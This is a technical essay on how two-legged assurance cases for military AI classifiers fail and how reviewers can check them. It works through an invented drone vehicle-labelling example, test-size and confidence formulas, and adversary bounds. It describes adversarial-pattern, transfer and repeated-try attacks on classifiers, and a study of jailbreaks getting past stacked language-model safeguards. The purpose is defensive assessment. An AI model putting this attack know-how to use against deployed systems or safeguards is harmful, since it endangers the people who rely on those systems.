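# How two-legged assurance arguments for military AI fail, and how to check one

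## What the two legs are and what they are meant to prove

An assurance argument is a reasoned case, with evidence, that a system is good enough for a stated use. Engineers call it a safety case when the property is safety. "Assurance case" is the wider term, which *The future of goal-based assurance cases* (Bishop, Bloomfield and Guerra) extends to properties such as security and reliability. The reader usually has to decide whether the system goes into service, and may be a nuclear inspector or a military programme office. *Safety and Assurance Cases* (Bloomfield and Bishop, 2010) listed military systems, offshore oil, rail transport and nuclear power among the fields where a safety case was compulsory.

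A machine-learning component learns its behaviour from examples instead of following rules a programmer wrote. For some of these components in military systems, the assurance argument has two legs, each made up of a claim, the evidence for it and the assumptions it depends on. The statistical leg uses a test on randomly sampled operational inputs to bound how often the component fails in ordinary use. The adversarial leg uses evidence about attacks to bound how badly an enemy, within stated limits, can make it fail. Together the legs support a joined claim that the component is acceptable both in ordinary use and under attack.

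In an invented example, a surveillance drone films a road, and a component picks out each vehicle and labels it military or civilian. An operator checks the image and the label before anyone acts on them. The component fails when it labels a civilian vehicle military or a military vehicle civilian. The operator may catch the error, but the claims below concern only the component, because how well a person checks a machine's labels needs separate evidence.

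### The statistical leg

The developers draw 3,000 vehicle images at random from the operational profile, which is the assumed distribution of inputs that the component will receive in use. For the drone, that means the expected mix of vehicles, roads, weather, flying heights and camera angles. Analysts determine the correct label for each image, and the component labels all 3,000 correctly. Testers call this a zero-failure test because they fix the number of random samples and pass the component only if it has no failures.

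The number comes from a short calculation. If the component's true failure rate is p, it gets one random image right with probability 1 − p, and it gets n independent images right with probability (1 − p)^n. The tester picks a failure rate p that would be just too high, and a small number α, and then makes n large enough that a component as bad as p would pass with probability α at most:

(1 − p)^n ≤ α, and therefore n ≥ ln(α) / ln(1 − p)

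Dividing by ln(1 − p) reverses the inequality because ln(1 − p) is negative. The confidence of the test is 1 − α. For a failure rate of 1 in 1,000 at 95% confidence, the formula gives −2.9957 / −0.0010005, or 2,994.2, so the tester needs 2,995 samples. At 99% confidence the tester needs 4,603, the figure that Bloomfield and Littlewood (2004) used for nuclear protection software in *On the use of diverse arguments to increase confidence in dependability claims*. The drone's 3,000 images are enough for the 95% claim but far too few for the 99% claim. At 99% confidence, 3,000 images with no failures support a failure rate of only about 1 in 650.

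Raising confidence from 95% to 99% takes about half as many samples again, while demonstrating a failure rate ten times lower takes ten times as many. *Computer Based Safety Systems* (2023), the Office for Nuclear Regulation's guide for inspectors of British nuclear plants, gives about 46,000 as the number of failure-free tests needed to demonstrate a failure rate of 1 in 10,000 at 99% confidence. The guide also treats 1 in 10,000 as the lowest failure rate that anyone can justifiably claim for a single computer-based safety system with current techniques.

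Good components can also fail the test. A component with a true failure rate of 1 in 10,000, a tenth of the rate in the drone claim, has about a 26% chance of failing on at least one of 3,000 images. Allowing one failure reduces this risk, but supporting the same claim at 95% confidence then takes 4,742 samples.

Strictly, the 95% means that a component that fails at least 1 time in 1,000 will pass the test at most 5% of the time. Bloomfield and Littlewood instead take it to mean that, given a clean result, the probability that the claim is false is at most 5%. This probability is the doubt in the claim. Their reading requires some prior opinion about the failure rate, but an assessor who starts by treating every rate as equally likely gets the same sample size to within one.

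Both readings hold only if the leg's assumptions are true. Bloomfield and Littlewood name two of these assumptions, that the test inputs represent what the system will meet in operation and that they are statistically independent. Video can easily violate the second. If the 3,000 images are successive frames of 40 vehicles, the test has closer to 40 independent samples than 3,000. Testing more images from the same profile does not reduce any remaining assumption doubt, which is the probability that an assumption under the leg is false.

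Even with sound assumptions, the result is an average failure rate. Suppose that 1 vehicle in 2,000 is an ambulance, and that the component labels every ambulance military but makes no other mistakes. Its failure rate is then 1 in 2,000, so the claim of 1 in 1,000 is true, and the component has a 22% chance of passing the test. In ordinary use, the errors at least affect only ambulances, which remain as rare as before.

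An enemy can make rare inputs common. Suppose that a pattern on a truck's roof makes the component classify the truck as civilian. No vehicle in the operational profile carries the pattern, so random sampling will not find it, whether the developers draw 3,000 images or three million. Once the enemy's crews learn of the pattern, they paint it on all their trucks, and the component misclassifies every one. The statistical claim is still true of the profile that the developers sampled, but the p in the formula is a probability under that profile's distribution of inputs, which the enemy has replaced with another.

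### The adversarial leg

The adversarial leg therefore makes a different kind of claim, that for every attack within the adversary bound, the component fails at most a fraction q of the time. The adversary bound is a statement of what the enemy can change, know, access and spend. For the drone, the bound might be that the enemy can cover up to a tenth of a vehicle's upper surface with paint or netting, and knows what type of model the drone carries but does not have a copy. He cannot reach the training data, the drone or its radio link, and he has the money and tools of a field workshop.

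In symbols, let A be the set of attacks that the bound allows and D the operational profile. The claim is then

for every attack a in A: Pr[the component mislabels a(x)] ≤ q, where x is a random draw from D

Unlike the statistical leg, this leg makes a claim about every attack within the bound. A clean random sample can't establish that claim because it only supports a statement about an average. A single attack that stays within the bound and pushes failures above q refutes the claim, but a hundred unsuccessful attacks don't prove it, since the next one might succeed.

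The word "attack" also needs a definition, since it could mean one fixed pattern for all vehicles or a rule for choosing a pattern to suit each vehicle. Suppose one pattern always fools the component on trucks and never on cars, another does the reverse, and trucks and cars are equally common. Either pattern alone gives a failure rate of 50%, but an enemy who matches the pattern to the vehicle gets 100%. A claim about fixed patterns is much easier to support than a claim about rules, but the claim about rules is the one to ask for because a real enemy can choose.

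The value of q can be far larger than p. If q is 1 in 20, the full claim for the drone is that the component mislabels fewer than 1 vehicle in 1,000 in ordinary use and at most 1 in 20 under any attack inside the bound. Combining the two into one overall rate would require guessing how often attacks will happen, but the enemy decides that, and he may well attack more once he sees that it works.

### Where two-legged arguments come from

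The two-legged form comes from nuclear power. In the 1980s Britain was planning Sizewell B, a pressurised water reactor. According to Hansard (1989), the official record, the minister Michael Spicer told Parliament that the reactor would have a computer-based primary protection system against all faults and a non-computerised secondary system against the more likely ones. Software was hard to assess because its faults are design mistakes, and engineers could not look up a failure rate for them as they could for a valve. The nuclear inspectorate would not consent to the use of the primary system's software until the operator, Nuclear Electric, made an acceptable safety case. According to Hansard's *Sizewell B*, the inspectorate wanted excellence of production, an independent assessment of the design, and comprehensive testing from prototype through to production.

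This led to an argument with two legs, one based on the quality of the design process and the other on direct evaluation of the system as built. The evaluation included static analysis, in which analysts examine the code without running it, and operational testing. Tooley and Stokes (1992), in *Dynamic testing of the primary protection system [at Sizewell B]*, described the plan to test a representative set of the equipment in the second half of that year.

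Britain's Ministry of Defence was working on similar lines, with help from nuclear specialists. In 1989, after finding defects in some operational systems and while its own scientific staff was shrinking, it published a draft of Def Stan 00-55, a standard for safety-related software in defence equipment. An interim version followed in 1991 and the full standard, *Def Stan 00-55*, in 1997. Its two legs were a logical proof about the program and a claim about the program's failure probability, based on statistical testing. Bloomfield and Bishop call it the first standard to require a software safety case explicitly, and describe its attitude to multi-legged arguments as "belt and braces rather than a wing and a prayer". They have a stake in this history, because their consultancy, Adelard, drafted the safety case requirements. The ministry later absorbed 00-55 into a broader standard, 00-56.

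Nuclear engineers still work this way. The ONR guide calls its two legs production excellence and independent confidence building. The first is a demonstration that the manufacturer built the system well, and the second is a thorough examination by people outside the manufacturer. *Assurance Cases Past, Present and Future* (Stroud, 2026), a talk by an Adelard engineer, includes a slide from the nuclear operator EDF Energy headed "Two-legged justification", which states that the same technique cannot be claimed for both legs. "Two-legged" is an engineering term for the structure of an argument, and cases for military classifiers have this structure too, though the people who build them may never use the term.

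### Legs that back each other up and legs that are both needed

In the older form, both legs support the same claim. In Bloomfield and Littlewood's example, the claim is that a plant's protection software fails on fewer than 1 in 1,000 demands, where a demand is an occasion when the plant needs the system to act. The testing leg is a run of 4,603 demands without a failure. The proof leg is a mathematical verification that the program implements its specification. From this the engineers conclude that the program has no faults of the kind the verification covers, a stronger claim that implies the 1 in 1,000 figure.

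Two-legged arguments have been compared to a 1-out-of-2 protection system, in which two channels monitor the plant and either can act alone, so the system fails only when both channels do. The two legs, proof and operational testing, have different weak points. Proof assumes that the formal specification captures what the engineers wanted, and operational testing can expose a mistake in the specification. Testing may be too short to give the confidence required, and proof can make up some of the shortfall.

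If one demand in the test ends in failure, the proof leg fails, because its claim was that such faults were absent. The testing leg may still support the argument's claim on its own. Bloomfield and Littlewood note that a record of 6,635 failure-free demands and one failure still supports the claim of 1 in 1,000 at 99% confidence.

The second leg guards against a mistake in the first that nobody has noticed. ONR accepts that inspectors might require less of one leg when the other is stronger, "but both legs need to be sound". If the independent checks find many faults, the operator has to re-examine the whole production process as well as correct the errors.

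The proof leg is hard to apply to machine learning because it needs a specification to prove the program against, and nobody can write down what a military vehicle is in terms of pixels. Adelard's *Characterisation of safety of AI technologies and AI framework* (2026), a report for ONR, names the general lack of a specification of expected behaviour as a main obstacle to assuring AI, along with opaque decision-making and the limits of testing. Stroud lists as an open question whether independent checks on AI can go beyond black-box testing, which looks only at inputs and outputs.

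In the military AI version of the argument, the statistical leg covers ordinary use, the adversarial leg covers attack, and the joined claim needs both. If someone finds a roof pattern that defeats the component, the statistical leg still holds but doesn't help against the attack, and using 30,000 clean samples instead of 3,000 wouldn't change that. The adversarial leg can give the statistical leg a little support. The bound allows an enemy to leave the vehicle unaltered, so a true adversarial claim also caps the ordinary failure rate at q. With q at 1 in 20, that cap is fifty times too loose for the statistical claim.

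In the older arrangement, both legs support the same claim, while in the military AI arrangement each leg supports a different part of a joined claim. A second leg of the older kind will usually reduce doubt in the claim, although Littlewood and Wright (2007), in *The use of multilegged arguments to increase confidence in safety claims*, found that it can sometimes increase it. A joined claim is always at least as doubtful as its weaker leg. Bloomfield and Littlewood warned that not all multi-legged arguments have the symmetry that their analysis relied on. The drone's two legs therefore don't provide the redundancy of the older arrangement, whatever the applicable military test rules require.

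An argument of this kind can fail in four main ways:

- The enemy can do something that the adversary bound leaves out, so the adversarial claim is true and concerns the wrong opponent.
- The adversarial evidence covers only attacks that the testers already knew, and an adaptive attack, designed with knowledge of this particular defence, succeeds inside the bound.
- The developers used the test data for hardening, which means changing the model so that it resists attacks or past failures, and a clean result on those data no longer predicts the failure rate on fresh ones.
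- One leg relies on the other without anyone having written this down, as when the statistical result belongs to a version of the model that hardening has since replaced.

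## Working out how much confidence the two legs give together

### Why more tests stop helping

The drone's 3,000 clean images leave about 5% doubt in the claim of fewer than 1 failure in 1,000, provided that the leg's assumptions are true. Bloomfield and Littlewood show how to include the chance that they aren't. Write α for the doubt that remains when the assumptions are true, and d for the assumption doubt. The claim can then be false in two ways:

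- The assumptions are true, with probability 1 − d, but the component is worse than claimed and passed by luck. The doubt in this case is at most α.
- The assumptions are false, with probability d. The test result then carries little weight, and Bloomfield and Littlewood assume the worst, that the claim is false.

Adding the two gives

doubt ≤ α(1 − d) + d

More clean images make α smaller, but the bound never drops below d. Suppose the drone's assessor has an assumption doubt d of 0.05. With 2,995 clean images, α is 0.05 and the bound is 0.0975. With 4,603 images, the bound is 0.0595. With 30,000 images, α is about one in ten trillion, and the bound is still 0.05.

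The bound, 1 − (1 − α)(1 − d), depends on α and d in the same way. When both are 0.05, halving either one lowers the bound to about 0.074. Halving α always takes about 700 more images, which is cheap. Halving d takes different work, such as comparing the assumed mix of vehicles and weather with recordings from real flights. Once α is well below d, money spent on more images from the same profile is mostly wasted.

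Assuming the worst is cautious, because the component may still be good enough even if the developers underestimated how often it rains. An assessor who thinks the claim would be false only half the time when the assumptions are false can lower the floor from d to d/2, but further testing won't get below that either.

### Two legs for the same claim

A second leg can lower the floor if it depends on different assumptions. Bloomfield and Littlewood first take two statistical legs that support the same claim, with α and d both equal to 0.1. One leg alone has a doubt of 0.19, which is 81% confidence. With two legs, the important number is r, the probability that both sets of assumptions are false. If at least one set is true, the doubt is at most α, and if neither is, they again count the claim as false:

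doubt ≤ α(1 − r) + r

This is the formula for one leg with r in place of d. If r is 0.05, confidence rises to 85.5%. If the assumptions are independent, r is 0.01 and confidence rises to 89.1%. If they always fail together, r is 0.1 and the second leg adds nothing.

Bloomfield and Littlewood derive the 85.5% for a special case in which the two sets of assumptions are never both true, which is impossible when each set is 90% likely to be true. The figure still holds because the formula also follows from a milder rule, that two sound legs give no more confidence than one. Under that rule, confidence can't pass 90% here. If two sound legs instead made the claim certain, independent assumptions would give 97.2%, but Bloomfield and Littlewood call that perhaps unrealistically optimistic.

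Pairing a proof leg with a test leg gives more confidence. If the proof's assumptions are true, the claim is certain, so the test matters only when they are false. They have a 10% chance of being false, and if the two legs' assumptions are independent, the test leg's doubt is still 0.19 in that case. The combined doubt is 0.1 × 0.19 = 0.019, or 98.1% confidence. In general, the doubt is at most α(d − r) + r. The table applies the formulas to several values of r. Bloomfield and Littlewood don't work out the proof-and-test rows for 0.10 and 0.05.

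| Argument | Probability that both sets of assumptions are false | Confidence |
|---|---|---|
| One test leg | – | 81% |
| Two test legs | 0.10 | 81% |
| Two test legs | 0.05 | 85.5% |
| Two test legs | 0.01 | 89.1% |
| One proof leg | – | 90% |
| Proof leg and test leg | 0.10 | 90% |
| Proof leg and test leg | 0.05 | 94.5% |
| Proof leg and test leg | 0.01 | 98.1% |

### How often mistakes are independent

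The gain from a second leg depends on r, and Bloomfield and Littlewood think it unreasonable to assume that the legs are independent. An engineer who discovers that the tests didn't represent real use has learned that the team understands the system less well than it thought. The engineer should also trust the formal specification less, even though nobody has found a fault in it.

Experience with other kinds of redundancy suggests that independence is hard to achieve. In 1986 John Knight and Nancy Leveson published an experiment on whether separately written versions of a program fail independently. Littlewood and Wright cite it, along with theoretical work, as evidence that independence is "extremely elusive". Bloomfield and Littlewood mention a study of measurements of physical constants, such as the speed of light, over more than a century. Physicists worked separately and checked one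 another, but still claimed more accuracy than they had.

In a more recent example from AI security, *How Diverse Are Layered Safeguards?*, Alotaibi and Ahmed (2026) tested seven safeguards that developers put around a language model to stop it from answering harmful requests. With no safeguard, their attacks succeeded on 74% of the requests. One safeguard blocked nearly everything, so they also studied the other six without it. Alone, each of the six let through between 65% and 75% of the requests. If the six failed independently, a stack of all of them would let through about 14%, the product of their rates, but the stack actually let through 57%.

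Much of the gap arises because some requests were hard to get answered with or without a safeguard, and they were largely the same requests each time. Multiplying the six rates counts those failed attacks again for every safeguard. Alotaibi and Ahmed also tried a more careful estimate, the share of requests on which all six safeguards failed when attacked separately. It was 47%, still ten points below the share the stack let through. On a second model, the same estimate was 1.3%, and the stack let through 6.3%.

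Both models in the study are small and old. Alotaibi and Ahmed also couldn't show that any two kinds of safeguard share a weakness of their own, because two runs of the same attack with no safeguard agreed about as closely as any pair of safeguards did. Multiplying separate failure rates still gave a far too favourable answer, which matters more to an assessor than the cause.

### When the specification and the test oracle are both wrong

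Littlewood and Wright worked out in detail how dependence between a proof leg and a test leg affects the combined argument. They used a Bayesian network, which is a diagram of uncertain quantities with arrows showing which depend on which, and a table of probabilities for each quantity. Their main quantities are the program's true failure rate, whether the specification is correct, whether the test oracle is correct, and the results of the proof and the tests. The test oracle is whatever decides if an output was right, which for the drone is the analysts who label the images.

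The claim is that the program fails on fewer than 1 in 1,000 demands. The calculation uses two pessimistic assumptions. If the specification is wrong, any program passes the proof, and if the test oracle is wrong, no test ever shows a failure.

For one set of beliefs, each leg alone leaves a doubt of 0.12, and the two together leave 0.045. That is a real gain, but smaller than multiplying the doubts would suggest, which gives 0.014. The 0.045 also depends on a favourable belief that the specification and the oracle tend not to be wrong together. The assessor in this example thinks the specification is 35% likely to be wrong and the oracle 50%, but puts the chance that both are wrong at 10%, when independent errors would make it 17.5%. (Littlewood and Wright describe the two errors as positively associated, but their table of probabilities makes the association negative.) With independent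 errors and the other inputs unchanged, their formula gives a doubt of about 0.07. With a positive association as strong as the negative one in the example, it gives about 0.09.

In a second example, the specification has a 20% chance of being wrong, and the program has passed both the proof and 4,602 tests. With these held fixed, the doubt is 0.00022 if the oracle is always right when the specification is wrong. If the oracle is always wrong when the specification is, the doubt is 0.098, more than 400 times as large. A wrong specification makes the proof worthless, so the assessor has only the tests, and a wrong oracle makes those worthless too.

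This can easily happen to the drone. Suppose the labelling guide for the training images wrongly lists armed pickup trucks as civilian, and the analysts who label the test images use the same guide. The component repeats the mistake, the analysts mark its answer correct, and the test results show no error.

In the strangest of Littlewood and Wright's examples, good test results make the assessor less confident. He starts 99.6% sure that the program meets the claim. After 17,921 tests without a failure, he is only 66.8% sure. He started out believing that a program built to a correct specification fails about 4 times in 10,000, so he expected about seven failures. A run without failures has a probability well under 1% if the oracle works, but is certain if the oracle is wrong. His probability that the oracle is wrong therefore rises from 0.6% to 47%. He also believes that a wrong oracle usually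 goes with a wrong specification, and that a program built to a wrong specification fails often, so he becomes less confident in the program.

In another example, adding a second leg lowers confidence. Testing alone, with 10,006 clean tests, raises the assessor's confidence from 80% to 99.96%, but adding a successful proof brings it down to 96.7%. The assessor believes that fewer than 1 program in 100 is free of faults, so a proof should rarely succeed if the specification is correct, whereas it always succeeds if the specification is wrong. A successful proof therefore makes him suspect the specification.

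Littlewood and Wright found these two sets of beliefs by computer search and don't claim that any real expert holds them. Still, the examples show that a long run without failures is also evidence about the assumptions, which the simple bound ignores because it keeps d fixed as the test results come in. If the drone's developers saw a few errors per 10,000 images in their own trials, and the official test then finds none in 18,000, the reviewer should check the labels. One way is to slip in images the component is known to get wrong and see whether the analysts count them as failures.

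### When the claim needs both legs

In the military form, the joined claim is false if either leg's claim is false, so doubts about the two legs add up, whereas in the older form they could cancel.

The sums below treat the test's 95% as a degree of belief, as Bloomfield and Littlewood do. With α and the assumption doubt d both at 0.05, the doubt in the drone's statistical leg is 0.0975. Let the doubt in the adversarial leg be 0.20. Only α comes from a calculation; d and the 0.20 are invented for illustration. No formula like the one for zero-failure tests could supply the 0.20, because it has to cover the chance that an attack nobody tried would succeed or that the evidence comes from a different version of the model.

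An assessor used to the older form might multiply the doubts. That gives 0.0975 × 0.20 = 0.0195, or about 98% confidence. This is the probability that at least one leg's claim is true, if the two are independent. For the joined claim both have to be true, and the calculation is different:

- The joined claim can't be more probable than its weaker part, so confidence is at most 1 − 0.20 = 80%.
- The probability that at least one part is false can't exceed the sum of the two doubts, 0.2975, so confidence is at least about 70%.

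Where the combined confidence falls in that range depends on how the doubts are related. If they are independent, it is 0.9025 × 0.80, or about 72%. If the statistical claim could be false only when the adversarial claim is also false, it is 80%. If the two are never false together, it is 70%. Unlike the older form, in which the legs do best when their mistakes fall in different places, a joined claim does best when the mistakes coincide, because there are then fewer ways to be wrong. Making the legs more diverse therefore doesn't help the joined claim.

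Reducing the larger doubt, here the adversarial one, raises confidence in the joined claim more than reducing the smaller. If the developers removed all doubt from the statistical leg, confidence would still be only 80%, because the adversarial doubt is 0.20. Halving the adversarial doubt to 0.10 instead would put confidence between 80% and 90%. To guarantee at least 95% however the doubts are related, the two must add up to no more than 0.05. An even split gives each leg 0.025. For the statistical leg, that means 4,603 clean images and 98.5% confidence in the assumptions.

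### How Assurance 2.0 handles dependence

Assurance 2.0 is a method for building and judging assurance cases. Its developers, Bloomfield and Rushby, set out their current way of calculating confidence in *Quantifying Confidence in Assurance 2.0 Arguments* (December 2025). They ask assessors to check first that the argument is logically sound, then to search for reasons it might be wrong, and only then to attach probabilities, using a formula chosen according to how the parts of the argument fit together. Bloomfield and Rushby used to multiply confidences, or add doubts, at every step. They now do this only in special cases, because it gave very low figures for almost any argument, whatever its structure.

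When two legs support the same claim, Bloomfield and Rushby multiply the doubts, but only if the legs are independent. They treat independence as a separate claim, called a sideclaim, and require evidence for it. If testing gives 95% confidence and code analysis gives 90%, the doubts of 5% and 10% multiply to 0.5%, so the pair gives 99.5%. If the assessor is only 90% sure that the legs are independent, the method multiplies 99.5% by 90%, which gives about 89.5%. The sideclaim is meant to limit the credit for diversity, but here it leaves the pair with less confidence than testing alone. A safer fallback, which Bloomfield and Rushby give for overlapping legs, is to use the confidence of the better leg, in this case 95%.

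When all the parts of a claim have to be true, the chain rule gives the combined confidence. It multiplies confidence in the first part by confidence in each later part, given that the parts before it are true. *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases* (Barrett, Fox and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a claim that a dangerous AI function will be out of service within a week. Staff would have to detect a new kind of attack within a day (48%), update the safety case within five days (81%) and take the system offline within another day (56%). The combined confidence is about 22%.

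The chain rule also applies to the drone's joined claim. The assessor's confidence in the statistical claim is 0.9025, and he also needs to know how confident he would be in the adversarial claim if he knew the statistical claim was true. Given the doubts above, that second confidence must lie between 0.78 and 0.89, and it is 0.80 if the two claims are independent.

Another of Bloomfield and Rushby's formulas is easy to misapply to this kind of claim, because ordinary use and attack look like two operating conditions. When an argument divides a problem into separate hazards or operating conditions, they average the confidences, weighting each by how much of the concern that part accounts for. With equal weights, the drone would get 85%, but a claim that needs both legs can't have more confidence than the 80% for its weaker leg.

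Where the parts depend on one another in more complicated ways, Bloomfield and Rushby recommend a Bayesian network. In their version of Littlewood and Wright's problem, with a weak test oracle, 33% of incorrect programs pass the tests. Requiring the specification to be easy to test against lowers this to 13%. They admit that their probabilities were "plucked from the air" but recommend the exercise because it shows which assumption the result depends on most.

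### Whether anyone can supply the numbers

All of these calculations need someone to state a probability for something that happens only once. No record exists of how often assumptions like the drone's have turned out false. Bloomfield and Littlewood called assigning the values a "huge difficulty" in 2004, and Littlewood and Wright's simplified network needs twelve of them. An expert has little basis for choosing between 0.02 and 0.08 for the assumption doubt, yet with many images, choosing 0.08 over 0.02 makes the statistical leg's doubt four times as large.

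Barrett and colleagues ran into this problem when they applied an earlier version of Assurance 2.0 to part of a safety case about whether an AI system could help people carry out cyberattacks. To be 95% confident in that part as a whole, they needed to be about 99.3% confident in each of its seven components. They doubted that anyone could reach that level for judgements about uncertain future events. To make the estimates repeatable, they proposed asking a panel of language models instead of human experts. A regulator could then reproduce the figure, but it could still be wrong.

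A second objection is that the formulas can give implausible results. Patrick Graydon and Michael Holloway of NASA examined twelve published methods and found that each could do so. In one, lowering confidence that a list of hazards was complete from 99.9% to 0.01% lowered confidence in the system's safety only from 90% to 86%. Bloomfield and Rushby reply that their method multiplies by that confidence, so the result would fall to almost zero, and that assessors would already have rejected the argument as unsound. This answers the example but doesn't help an assessor who can't tell whether his doubt is 0.02 or 0.08. Bloomfield and Rushby also acknowledge surveys in which few practitioners were enthusiastic about quantitative methods, and they cite the loss of the space shuttle Challenger, where managers relied on numerical estimates over the engineers' concerns.

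The objection is serious for any argument that depends on the exact figure. If a programme office requires 95% confidence, a calculated 95.4% doesn't establish that the requirement is met. The objection matters much less for the error in the drone example, because the assessor doesn't need precise probabilities to see that 98% is too high.

Giving a range is more honest than giving a single value. Suppose the drone's assessor can say only that the doubt in the adversarial leg lies between 0.10 and 0.40. With the statistical doubt at 0.0975, confidence in the joined claim lies anywhere between 50% and 90%. That range is too wide to support a decision to field the component, but the assessor can still use it to decide where to spend money next. Removing the statistical doubt would raise the bottom of the range only to 60%, while settling the adversarial doubt at 0.10 would raise it to 80%.

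## Checking the assumed adversary against what an enemy can do

The adversarial claim for the drone covers every attack in A, the set of attacks that the adversary bound allows. Let B be the set of attacks that the real enemy can carry out. The claim protects the people who rely on the drone only if every attack in B is also in A. If an attack in B lies outside A, the claim does not limit how often the component fails against it, and the component may fail every time.

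A few attacks outside the assumed bound are enough to push the failure rate above the cap q. Suppose one enemy truck in ten carries a disguise that falls outside the bound and always works, while the other nine stay within it. The failure rate can then reach 0.9 × 0.05 + 0.1 = 0.145, nearly three times the claimed cap of 0.05.

The formula for assumption doubt applies here too, with δ in place of α and e in place of d. Here δ is the doubt in the claim if the enemy keeps to the bound, and e is the probability that the real enemy does not. The adversarial doubt of 0.20 in the drone example could therefore consist of δ = 0.10 and e = 0.11. Further attack tests inside the bound lower δ but not e. Lowering e requires evidence about the enemy, which the people who test models rarely have.

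### Taking the bound apart

A reviewer can check the drone's bound by listing each kind of limit on its own line and asking what evidence supports it. This reveals a gap, because the bound doesn't limit how many times the enemy may try.

The first check is on the kind and size of the change, which the bound limits to paint or netting on a tenth of the vehicle's upper surface. A crew that throws a tarpaulin over half the truck has exceeded the bound on size, and a crew that fits a false canvas body has exceeded it on kind. The sign of trouble in the documents is that the threat assessment describes nets and tarpaulins, the attack report gives a size such as 8/255 of the range of a colour value, and nobody has converted one into the other.

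Physical attacks need a separate check, because most attack software alters the image file after the camera has recorded it. A real enemy alters the truck or its surroundings, which the camera then records through haze, from some height and angle. He can't set individual pixels, but he can make changes that no small adjustment of pixels would imitate. The National Academies' *AI Technical Risks Under Operational Conditions* (2023), a chapter written for the US Air Force, lists camouflage, concealment and deception as attacks an enemy can still use even when cyber defences are strong. If the adversarial evidence includes no photographs of altered objects, or only photographs from one height in one season, the leg covers an enemy who edits image files but not one who alters objects in the field.

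The argument assumes that the enemy has no copy of the model. The National Academies committee partly supports this assumption, because it found that attacks which need unimpeded access to a model are unlikely to be practical against fielded systems with ordinary protections. But it also warns that an enemy may develop an attack on a model he can get and then use it on one he can't. Shipp, Clouse and colleagues (2020), writing for a working group of US defence and intelligence organisations in *Advancing the Research and Development of Assured Artificial Intelligence and Machine Learning*, thought this transfer of attacks especially relevant to governments, whose models may not be openly available. The reviewer should therefore check whether the parts list names a public model as the starting point, since the enemy can download that model and practise on it. The reviewer should also check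 whether the "no access" assumption accounts for a drone that crashes on the enemy's side of the front line.

The number of tries matters because an enemy can experiment in the field. If each new pattern independently has a 1% chance of defeating the component, an enemy who tries a hundred patterns has a 63% chance of finding at least one that works. He needs some sign of success, but it can be as crude as which trucks come back. Attack reports usually include a limit on tries, and the reviewer should ask where it came from. A limit that the testers chose to fit their schedule is unrelated to how many tries an enemy would have.

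An enemy's computing budget is easy to underestimate when the bound on the adversary describes the soldiers on the road. A field workshop only has to paint the adversarial pattern, which a laboratory a thousand kilometres away can compute. The laboratory needn't be large. *Adversarial Frontiers* (Scionis, Melis and colleagues, 2026) compared attacks on 30 hardened models using a single data-centre processor. The sign of this mistake is a bound that describes a unit with hand tools when the threat assessment names a state.

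The last limit concerns which part of the system the enemy attacks. Shipp and colleagues complained that research on defences concentrated on the model and neglected the rest of the process, from data collection to deployment. The drone also has a camera, a radio link, a supply of training data and an operator. An enemy who jams the link or tampers with the images used for retraining doesn't have to fool the model. The National Academies committee expected ordinary cyber weaknesses to remain a primary route to AI components, and found that the effect of attacks on people working with AI was not well understood. The reviewer can compare the system diagram with the adversarial claim. Every arrow that enters the diagram from outside should be covered by the bound or another part of the assurance case, or listed as an accepted risk.

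An enemy can be well within some of these limits and still exceed others. For example, an enemy with little knowledge and no computers can still make a kind of change that the assumed adversary cannot.

### How far resistance to one kind of attack carries over

A model hardened against one kind of change can remain vulnerable to others. In *Adversarial Training and Robustness for Multiple Perturbations*, Tramèr and Boneh (2019) used CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small photographs in ten classes, to harden a model against faint noise that may shift every colour value in an image by up to 4 parts in 255. Under that noise, the model classified 71.0% of 1,000 test images correctly. Accuracy fell to 8.7% when the attacker could choose, for each image, between the noise and a small rotation or shift of the picture, and to 16.4% when the alternative to the noise was a more concentrated change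 to the colour values.

Hardening a model against both the noise and the rotations raised accuracy under either attack to 65.7%. Tramèr and Boneh then combined the attacks, using a fraction of the permitted noise and the remaining fraction of the permitted rotation, and accuracy fell to 56.0%. A bound that lists kinds of change as alternatives may therefore leave out mixtures of them. The drone's bound allows "paint or netting", and tests with paint alone and netting alone wouldn't cover a truck with some of each.

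Tramèr and Boneh also proved that the conflict is unavoidable in one simple setting. Each input has one strong feature that usually matches the correct answer and many weak features that each lean slightly towards it. Faint noise can push all the weak features the wrong way at once but can't flip the strong one, while a concentrated change can flip the strong feature but can't move enough of the weak ones. A classifier therefore resists one attack or the other, depending on which features it uses, and for attacks of the sizes in the proof, no classifier can bring its average error over the two below one half. They stress that the setting is much simpler than real data, so the proof doesn't show that a drone's component must have this conflict, but it does explain why hardening a component against one attack can leave it vulnerable to another.

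Kang, Sun and colleagues (2019), in *Testing Robustness Against Unforeseen Adversaries*, tested models against attacks that the developers hadn't prepared for. They hardened 48 models on photographs in 100 classes, using eight kinds of attack. Their main measure averages a model's scores against six kinds of change that are meant to play no part in its training, including simulated fog, simulated snow and a warping of the image. For each kind, they added up the model's accuracy at six attack sizes and divided by the total for models hardened against that kind. A score of 100 means the model does as well as one prepared for the attack. The table shows how the results changed as they hardened a model against faint noise of increasing strength.

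| Largest noise in training (parts in 255) | Accuracy without attack | Score against the same kind of noise | Average score against the six other kinds |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 86.7% | 7.3 | 14.0 |
| 4 | 83.9% | 72.1 | 42.3 |
| 8 | 79.8% | 82.6 | 42.2 |
| 16 | 74.5% | 89.1 | 37.5 |
| 32 | 70.8% | 88.1 | 31.8 |

Some hardening helped against everything. Past a noise level of 4, however, the score against the familiar noise kept rising for a while, but the average score against the other kinds fell. A developer who reported only the familiar noise would have shown an improvement between 4 and 16 while the model became easier to fool in other ways. Moderate hardening tripled the average score, so the National Academies committee's conclusion that defences built for known attacks "are not effective for novel attacks" is too strong for these results. Even so, the best model in the table scored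 less than half of what a prepared model would.

The pattern has persisted in newer models. Scionis and colleagues attacked 20 hardened models on CIFAR-10 and ten on ImageNet, a larger collection of photographs, using four ways of measuring the size of a change. One CIFAR-10 model, which its developers had hardened against faint noise over the whole image, ranked first of the 20 against that noise, averaged over all attack sizes. It classified 66.7% of images correctly under noise of the usual test size, but only 7.8% when changes could be concentrated in a few places, up to a total equal to turning four black pixels white. Its resistance did carry over to a third kind of change, which limits the overall distance between the original and altered images, and there it classified 62.7% correctly. The model that ranked first against changes to a small number of pixels classified none of the test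 images correctly under faint noise.

In the same experiment, the number of queries mattered much less than the kind of attack. Scionis and colleagues counted each forward or backward run of the model as one query and attacked with budgets of 4,000, 8,000 and 12,000 queries per image. Against faint noise, the first-ranked model scored 66.7% at all three budgets, but changing the kind of attack lowered its score by 59 points. The comparison isn't exact, because there is no common scale for faint noise and concentrated changes. All the attacks were also digital and assumed full access to the model, so the results are weak evidence about physical attacks such as paint on a truck.

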